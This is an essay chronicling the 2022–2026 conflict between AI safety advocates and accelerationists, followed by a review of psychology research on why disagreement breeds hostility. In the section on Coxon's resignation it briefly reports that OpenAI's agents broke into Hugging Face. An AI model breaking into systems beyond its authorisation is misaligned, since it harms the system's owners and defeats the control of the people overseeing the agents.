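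Some safety researchers replied by attacking the character of e/acc supporters. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, guessed at a motive, telling Dodds that e/acc was "a balm" for researchers who earn "obscene amounts of money" by automating other people's jobs. Andrew Critch, who runs the safety research firm Encultured AI, said many people in e/acc either don't believe in the threat of extinction or "think that it's okay". Critch had some evidence for this, since Verdon had said that e/acc owes no particular loyalty to biological life.

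A few people engaged with groups they disagreed with. In November 2023 the musician Grimes played at an e/acc club night where banners read "ACCELERATE OR DIE". She said she disagreed deeply with the movement but wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory".

### The pause letter and Andreessen's essays

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 brought the dispute to a much larger public. Its signatories, who included Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, accused laboratories of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers couldn't understand or reliably control. The letter concerned the pace of development and who should set it, and gave no date for AGI.

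Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Gebru and other ethics researchers objected that it overlooked the harm existing systems were doing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to enforce a worldwide ban by military action, and argued that even a nuclear war would be less dangerous than uncontrolled superintelligence. These positions were easy for accelerationists to attack.

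The laboratories continued their work. But in May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from Hendrycks's centre that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed it, so people who had disagreed in March about a pause now agreed, at least in public, about the danger.

Marc Andreessen attacked that agreement in June, in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". According to Texas Public Radio, he argued that fears of extinction were overblown and that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed. He also divided supporters of AI regulation into "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules, and "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology but, in his account, help the bootleggers. The names come from Prohibition in the United States, which both preachers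 and illegal sellers of alcohol had reason to support.

In October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which called it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI that would have saved lives. He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but it is difficult to call a policy murder without accusing its supporters. He also assumed that delaying AI would lead to more deaths than rushing it, which is the question in dispute.

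### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Some directors had ties to effective altruism, and many accelerationists immediately saw the decision as an attempt to stop AGI. Eight hours after the dismissal, an AI entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen posted "E/Acc!", and Verdon wrote that "No one will trust doomers ever again". Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days.

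Later evidence doesn't fit this reading well. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little role in the decision. By this account, the directors mainly feared that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision. Employees had accused him of dishonesty and sometimes "psychologically abusive" behaviour. Altman denied trying to manipulate the board but admitted he had sometimes been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it. In March 2024 OpenAI summarized an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

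Dodds's source sympathized with the directors, and the summary came from a company that Altman was running again. Existential risk plays little or no part in either account. Because the accounts come from opposite sides, their agreement is fairly strong evidence against the story that this was a conflict between doomers and accelerationists.

Still, safety played some part in the quarrel, though differences over AI timelines don't explain it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. He had also complained about a paper she co-wrote that compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic. Directors can't supervise safety through a chief executive who they think is misleading them, so for the board, safety was tied to Altman's honesty and power.

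Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo had left the month before and refused to promise not to criticize OpenAI, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. After a public outcry, the company released former employees from such promises. Many of the same people then fought over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September.

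### Money, lawyers and the charge of capture

Accelerationists entered electoral politics in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a political committee modelled on Fairshake, which had spent tens of millions of dollars for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spreading money among friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future has one affiliate that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can pay for advertisements without naming its donors. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz together gave another $25 million in 2025.

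Leading the Future says it supports innovation and responsible national policies. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, said the committee wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Both descriptions may be true, because the committee's founders disagree with safety campaigners about policy and chose a method that works partly by frightening politicians the committee never has to campaign against.

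In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded on X to the essay in which Jack Clark had described himself as an uneasy optimist. Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve a company they should restrain. He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said harmed start-ups.

Vox explains how such a strategy would work. If every developer had to run expensive tests and employ a large compliance team, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could easily afford to, but many start-ups couldn't. Talk of danger would also give the large companies a reason to keep their models closed. Anthropic did help write New York's and California's AI laws, as the theory would predict.

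Amodei replied that month that his company agreed with the administration on much of AI policy, and that SB 53, the Californian law it had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, at least for that law, but it leaves open whether Anthropic expects to gain on its larger rivals. In another defence, Thezvi argues that AI companies discourage their own staff from speaking about extinction and wouldn't do so if the warnings were marketing. That is evidence against a publicity stunt, but weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a company can lobby for favourable rules and still prefer its engineers to keep quiet. Accelerationists also have interests, and Vox finds that they rarely acknowledge how well their principles match those interests.

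Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, and during the case OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at his home. The subpoena covered his private messages with legislators, former OpenAI employees and others. Calvin called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode.

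Kwon's explanation would justify questions about money, but it fits less well with a demand for messages to legislators, or with OpenAI's subpoena to the Midas Project, a watchdog that had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, who led work on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the affair didn't look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so. The subpoenas were part of a fight between OpenAI and its critics over its corporate structure and over who could influence the law, and had little to do with timelines.

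### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic fought the government over what the military could do with Claude. Amodei had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can strike without human authorization. According to Vox, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to permit both uses, and Amodei refused. The administration retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist that bars other government contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI then agreed to supply ChatGPT for classified work.

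The dispute was about deployment and state power, so someone who expects no superintelligence for a century could still side with Amodei, and accelerationists who dislike government control had a reason to. The dispute became part of the wider divide largely because officials linked the two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, apparently referring to this episode, accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

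At the same time, Anthropic was disappointing people on the safety side. In February it abandoned its pledge to stop training more powerful models once their capabilities outpaced its ability to understand and control them, citing competition and the lack of regulation. Vox reports that some effective altruists consider its pace reckless, and that Yudkowsky believes the company will probably get everyone killed.

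### Threats and violence

Two violent attacks took place in the United States in April 2026. On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a new data centre, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later a man set fire to the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco with a petrol bomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested a 20-year-old, who was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty to charges including two counts of attempted murder.

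Nobody died in either attack. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classed both as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no organization directing them. The center considers opposition to AI mostly peaceful but worries that a minority might come to see violence as legitimate. Gibson's neighbours had objected to the data centre's pollution and its use of water and electricity, so the first attack seems to have arisen from a different dispute from the one over AI safety.

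Company employees have also received threats. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that somebody was going to kill one of its executives. The same month, another man allegedly threatened the children of the company's staff. Some threats are unrelated to the politics of AI. In December, South Korean police searched the home of a man who had told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He said he had been joking because the chatbot's answers frustrated him, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

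### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Employees of the AI companies had already expressed alarm publicly before September. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of the American frontier companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, helped organize the letter.

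Coxon announced his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and about four months at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes his argument from the slogans. Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He said researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

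Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger has much the same fear that led Coxon to leave, but thinks it is a reason to stay, so Coxon's quarrel with his employer can't have come from different beliefs about the danger.

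Other researchers announced departures soon afterwards. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind's safety team and wrote that humanity might be running out of time. Josh Engels, from the same team, said he had joined METR because current systems might not be aligned enough to improve themselves safely. The Free Press Journal presents both as part of a wave that Coxon began, but Engels said he had left three weeks earlier, which would put his decision before Coxon's post. Robert O'Callahan later resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, though he said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues.

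After Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay of 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support that week for slowing down or for more outside oversight.

Coxon's critics asked who had helped him. Sacks argued on the *All-In* podcast that an existing network of campaigners had spread the message. *Follow the Power*, an article in the newsletter amuseonx that sides with Sacks, lists the evidence. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's own post. The first three people to share the post with comments were Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, all within 15 minutes. A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn had recommended grants to Encode and to Kokotajlo's organization, and Tallinn had led an early investment in Anthropic.

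In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a milder version of the charge. He considers Coxon sincere but says Coxon feared AGI before joining either company and chose his moment with the help of experienced allies. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes much further and alleges a premeditated effort that also included the July letter.

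The timing makes it very likely that Coxon briefed a newspaper in advance, as people with an announcement often do. The grants show that safety campaigners share donors, which is a reason to be slower to count them as independent voices. They don't show that anybody directed Coxon, and amuseonx concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The Stanford Review's method is looser still, because it counts a former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose purpose is to promote technological progress, as a tie to effective altruism.

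Sacks had a better point about what Coxon revealed. When *WIRED* asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He revealed no hidden documents or accidents, so his warning was mostly a forecast about where competition would lead, which limits its value as evidence of misconduct. But his main complaint was about what the companies were doing openly, and a hidden document would have added little to that.

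### The government's counter-attack

Trump responded to the company leaders on 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay. He called demands for regulation "treasonous" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. The next day, in a series of posts and a call to a technology conference over Jensen Huang's phone, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. In one post he described AI's critics as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reported his prediction that people would soon find out these critics worked for enemies of American interests.

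In a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His claim that regulation would ruin the industry is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, which held that regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors. Different rules might have these different effects, but the same rule can hardly do both to the same company. Trump also didn't consider that the leaders might be calling for regulation because they are frightened.

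Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, interpreted the word "hoax" more mildly, telling reporters that the president was rejecting claims that everyone would be dead in ten years. Many safety researchers would agree that such a claim is far too certain. Hubinger estimates a chance of up to 90% that it won't happen.

Officials then criticized effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, described the push for AI safety as the product of a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The administration worries about falling behind China, but Forlini suggests that effective altruists are also a convenient political target. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, about 70% leaned left, most were men, and the average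 age was 32.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, made the fullest case in an essay for *The Free Press*. According to The Free Press Journal, he blamed effective altruists for an unfounded panic and said they wanted to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. His main example was Sam Bankman-Fried, who promised to spend his cryptocurrency fortune on protecting humanity and went to prison for stealing from his customers. The example shows that a swindler can use the movement's language, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon or Hubinger is right about AI. Sankar's worry about control deserves more attention, and Coxon shares a version of it, since he too objects to a few private organizations deciding for everyone.

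The same outlet had published Tyler Cowen's argument that slower development wouldn't necessarily be safer. An economist and a safety researcher can debate that argument without speculating about each other's motives.

Insults continued into the autumn. *The New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and a White House memo mocked its followers' concern for animal welfare by accusing them of preferring "shrimp over families". Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret and that it should explain them better, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

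Some of the companies' critics joined neither side. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said that nobody should trust "self-interested billionaires" to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous.

### October to December 2026

Relations in Washington were better than Trump's posts suggest. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord. Soon afterwards, a Senate subcommittee heard evidence on rogue AI from Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research. One observer, a supporter of stricter rules quoted by thezvi, found senators of both parties well informed and eager to legislate.

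Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of a "significant breach of trust" over sensitive information.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million over the whole campaign for the November elections. Both totals are higher than Politico's counts. The groups' clearest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost that primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him.

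In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in riskier races lost, including a Republican senator in South Carolina on whom it spent $4.1 million. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI legislation. Brad Carson, one of Public First's founders, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates the result, because Democrats did well across the country for many reasons.

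The donors showed signs of retreat before the vote. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI committees were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Brockman had withdrawn a further gift of $25 million in September, the month Coxon resigned.

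Coxon was in the news again on 13 November, when he attacked a chart that Anthropic had shown investors. It plotted the company's "compute multiplier", a measure of training efficiency. A multiplier of 4 means Anthropic can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Coxon saw a line that bent upwards and concluded that progress was faster than exponential. He asked for a pause in 2027 in work on the most advanced models.

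The chart's axis had no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points rested on internal approximations and were only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reported that Thariq, a former Anthropic employee, called the footnote ordinary legal wording and took the chart seriously. Khattab has the stronger position on the shape of the curve, because a bend means little if nobody outside the company knows how accurately it placed the points.

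By then Coxon was facing questions about his own finances. His protest had cost him money, because he left Anthropic before his shares there fully vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. After being widely mocked, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organizations. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined a protest outside its headquarters calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

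Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days later. Amodei called it a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also moved dozens of employees from developing new models to security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic's shares rose by 8%, so investors evidently didn't expect caution on this scale to cost the company much.

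## Whether disagreement causes hostility

Several of the conflicts between 2022 and 2026 were mainly about money, power or a job, and people with very different forecasts sometimes got on well. Still, psychologists have described how disagreement could produce ill will. People who differ over AI could come to treat their opinion as membership of a group, and then assume that the other group has bad motives. The research behind these steps is mostly about political parties and nations. No published study appears to measure hostility between AI safety researchers and accelerationists directly, so the argument relies on analogy and on measurements of related disputes.

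### How an opinion becomes an identity

Social identity theory holds that people get much of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. According to *The evolving study of political polarization*, a research review, this leads them to favour their own group and belittle others. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971. They told each British schoolboy that he preferred the paintings of either Klee or Kandinsky, then asked him to divide money between other boys identified only by number and group. The boys favoured their own group, and sometimes accepted less money for it to widen its lead over the other. They had no quarrel about painting, so a group label can produce favouritism even when there is almost no disagreement.

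Some people in the AI debate chose the label "e/acc" for themselves, while "doomer" and "decel" came from opponents. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) warn about people sorting themselves into camps, so that anyone's view on one question predicts their views on all the others. Conflict researchers consider such sorting a risk factor for destructive conflict. It removes people with mixed views, who can vouch for one group to another. The AI field still has many of them, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, who is an uneasy optimist, and the safety researchers who work for the companies they worry about.

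*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that arguments about extinction from AI could become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change had. By September 2026 the Pentagon was contrasting effective altruism with "Americanism", but voters hadn't divided in the same way. In polling by David Shor, which thezvi quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act on AI immediately, even after hearing about competition with China, but AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, roughly level with crime. This division seems to exist mainly among officials, activists and people in the industry.

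People can also be loyal to a group without wishing to harm its rivals. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* describes games in which football fans, and later supporters of political parties, could keep their money, help their own side, or choose an option that expressed hostility to the other side. Hostility depended on how much enmity the groups already had and on whether the conflict was about morality. This is a bad sign for the dispute over AI, because Marc Andreessen calls delay a form of murder and safety campaigners accuse companies of gambling with everyone's lives.

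### Why people assume bad motives

People tend to explain their own side's part in a conflict more generously than their opponents'. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans how much a party was driven into conflict by love of its own side and by hatred of the other. Each person rated one party, chosen at random. On average, people rated love at 4.47 and hate at 3.63 for their own party, and love at 3.53 and hate at 4.56 for the opposing party. Surveys of Israelis and Palestinians found a similar pattern, though Palestinians rated hatred almost as highly as love when judging their own side's motives.

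In another survey, of 498 Israelis, people who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was −0.23, so beliefs about motives accounted for only about 5% of the variation in willingness. The survey also can't show whether these beliefs made people unwilling to negotiate or the reverse. The experiment is only a rough parallel to the AI debate, where people accuse each other of greed or a desire for control more often than of hatred.

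People also tend to exaggerate how much their opponents dislike them. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and followed another 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked each other about equally, but each group overestimated how much the other disliked it, and this overestimate predicted hostility. A researcher who believes that accelerationists despise her might therefore become hostile even if most of them have no opinion of her.

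This mistake seems to depend on competition. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2020) reports seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants in all. People overestimated how negatively another group viewed their own group's actions in several competitive settings, but not in cooperative ones. If the result applies to AI, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic should overestimate each other's disapproval more when they compete for a contract than when they share information about a security threat.

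Disagreement can also lead to suspicion more directly. Bristow and colleagues point out that a person's estimate of the chance of rogue AI affects whether they believe that people who warn about it are sincere. If the danger seems absurd to a listener, a hidden motive is the easiest explanation for the warning. Similarly, a researcher who finds the danger obvious may conclude that an executive who denies it is lying.

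The size of the alleged danger may make this worse. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found that Americans who felt more threatened rated the other party more harshly but rated their own party about the same. Few disagreements are as threatening as those over whether a company might kill everyone or a proposed law might destroy someone's business. The study's result is a correlation, however, and disliking a group could also make it seem more threatening.

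Some evidence suggests that people are less quick to assume bad motives than this research implies. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that Democrats and Republicans each rated the other side as more unintelligent than immoral. Someone who thinks an opponent is mistaken may try explaining the facts, which makes little sense with an opponent who is lying. The best-known attacks in the AI debate are mostly about motives. David Sacks accused Anthropic of a deliberate strategy, and Andrew Critch suspected that many people in e/acc were content with extinction. But prominent attacks are a biased sample, and most people in the field may simply think the other side is wrong.

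### Similar disagreements with different results

Disagreement alone does not seem to cause hostility, since people who disagree more are not always more hostile. Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan worked on a joint statement despite their differences over AGI, while Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both endorsed slower AI development but run companies that are bitter rivals. The obvious difference is commercial competition, since neither Kokotajlo nor Narayanan loses much if the other prospers.

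Tyler Cowen and Shyam Sankar both wrote essays in *The Free Press* opposing a slowdown, but only Sankar attacked the people behind the policy. Their shared opposition can't explain that difference. Sankar is an executive at a defence software company and Cowen is an economist, but two essays are too few to show that their occupations explain it.

Research on American politics has also found only an inconsistent link between policy differences and dislike. Shanto Iyengar, Gaurav Sood and Yphtach Lelkes reported in 2012 that Democrats and Republicans had come to dislike each other much more since the 1980s. Political scientists call this emotional distance affective polarization. The three researchers thought exposure to campaign attacks on the other party was a more plausible cause than policy views.

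Disagreement and hostility can move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that ChatGPT made the content of online political discussion more polarized, because replies aligned more closely with the politics of the posts they answered. But hostility and toxicity fell among both allies and opponents. This is better evidence about tone than about ill will, because a chatbot can make a comment more polite without reducing its author's ill will.

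These comparisons suggest that disagreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for hostility. They don't show that it has no effect, since the joint statement came from people who were willing to talk from the start. A fair test would follow many people with similar views and interests and see what happened to those who came to disagree.

### Money, elections, status and social media

Commercial interest explains the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic better than any difference in timelines. It also gives investors a reason to attack anyone who proposes expensive rules. It doesn't explain as well why the founders of e/acc mocked effective altruists early on, since they had no obvious profit to gain from it.

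Election spending came too late to have started the hostility. Supporters of e/acc were using "doomer" as an insult in 2022, three years before Leading the Future began raising money. But campaigns may have spread the insult to people who had never heard of e/acc. The 2012 research on American parties makes this plausible, since attack advertising gives voters reasons to dislike an opponent.

Competition for status may explain why groups that want similar rules quarrel. Bristow and colleagues describe how AI ethics researchers resent the money and attention that extinction risk gets. Those researchers say that companies have punished some of them professionally for raising present harms, and that some people in AI safety gloated over their own press coverage. Some people in safety dismissed these complaints as arguments about status, and so questioned the researchers' motives. Status also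 mattered to e/acc from the start, because Guillaume Verdon wanted engineers to be seen as heroes.

Social media may reward the rudest people, but the evidence is weak. People who post a lot about politics may feel hated because of what they post, or they may post because they already felt hated. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used repeated surveys of the same people during the 2020 American election to separate these possibilities. It found that differences between people were related to feeling hated in different ways than changes within one person were. Comparing heavy and light posters therefore can't show how posting affects a person.

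Suspicion can also be reasonable, because many of the people involved have conflicts of interest. Andreessen's firm owns shares in many of the companies that regulation would affect. On the other side, according to amuseonx, Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and the fund associated with him recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

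Another dispute concerns Humans First, a group that organized a national day of protest against data centres. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot* says that effective altruists in San Francisco created and funded the group, then made conservatives its public face. According to The Dossier, Virginia Heffernan of The New Republic replied that the activists had fostered the group and then handed it over. The Dossier concludes that it and Heffernan agree on the facts and disagree only about intentions. But it also claims that the founders still control the group, which is hard to reconcile with a handover. The group's accounts and minutes would be better evidence of who controls it than speculation about anyone's sincerity.

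Suspicion is less reasonable when the accusations have no bearing on the work. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026) criticized the evaluator METR for working with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, and because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. The link to RAND at least raises a question about METR's independence. Someone's opinion about immigration doesn't make their measurements of software agents wrong, though it may lead conservative readers to distrust them.

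Competition and real conflicts of interest explain more of the hostility than disagreement alone does. Disagreement still contributes, because it makes the other side's statements seem insincere and provides an argument for people who have something to gain.

### Measurements of neighbouring disputes

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of hostility over AI. It collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit forums between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen forums opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted debates between the sides, and four, such as r/OpenAI, covered AI in general. About 336,000 posts remained after the researchers removed deleted posts and those with almost no text.

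A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Criticism of a company counted only if it was insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand and compared ten automatic classifiers with their judgments. The best classifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, identified 79% of the posts the researchers considered toxic, and they agreed that 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic. GPT-5.4-mini then labelled the remaining posts and recorded the main target of each toxic post.

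| Forums | Posts | Toxic | Main targets of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Opposing AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Debating AI | 8,896 | 24.7% | Each side about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

In the forums devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, nearly seven times the rate in the general forums. The rate did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the supporting, opposing and debating forums. People in the general forums mostly insulted the technology and its makers, while people in the largest partisan forums on both sides mostly insulted each other.

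This fits the idea that hostility grows when people gather as members of a side, and so does the timing. In March 2025, when OpenAI's new image generator set off a controversy over pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the number of posts in the partisan forums rose by 141%, but the share that were toxic barely changed. However, people who already enjoy insulting opponents may choose to join a forum such as r/FuckAI, so the comparison can't show that membership made anyone hostile.

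The study provides little evidence about safety researchers or e/acc. One forum, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94% of the posts in the supporting group, and many of the opposing forums are also about art and low-quality generated images. r/AIDangers, the opposing forum whose name is closest to AI safety, supplied less than 4% of that group's posts. Most of these people are arguing about artists' work and livelihoods, which doesn't require a view on when AGI will arrive. The study also excludes comments, where much of the quarrelling on Reddit happens.

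One result suggests that hostile talk and hostile action are different things. Zhang and colleagues also looked for posts about resisting AI, such as advice on altering images to disrupt training. Within the same forum, people who wrote those posts were less likely than others to write toxic ones.

A smaller analysis covers people in the AI safety dispute itself, but its method is weaker. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult", that AI safety belonged to the "woke left", and that METR couldn't be trusted. All nine spiked after the resignation.

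Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had generated and amplified much of the criticism. These accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen's investment firm and the *All-In* podcast. He also found frequent critics with no known links to industry, and a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as hype.

Johnston has an interest in this dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and his article openly sides with the people under attack. He searched for attacks on AI safety but not for safety advocates insulting accelerationists, so his results can't show which side is more hostile or how hostile a typical accelerationist is. One of the nine lines, that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, is an ordinary policy argument that needn't involve ill will.

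The spike doesn't prove coordination either, because Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and many people would have responded without instructions. Still, the analysis is useful evidence that organized political interests took part, which an account of private individuals quarreling over timelines would omit.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers have studied the split between AI safety and AI ethics much more closely than the conflict with accelerationists. The safety and ethics groups both want companies to face more outside control, so their split is a good test of whether agreement on policy prevents hostility. For the same reason, it can't replace evidence about the conflict with accelerationists.

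Disagreement doesn't seem to cause the hostility. Bristow and colleagues find that AI ethics and AI safety researchers support many of the same policies, and that both groups think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously. Yet some ethics researchers have traced all of AI safety's concerns to eugenics, and some people in safety have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues". Bristow and colleagues call the two camps stereotypes and note that many people fit neither, so the insults may come from a small minority.

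Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They assigned papers that used terms from only one list to that field and counted the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They then classified authors by the terms in all their papers.

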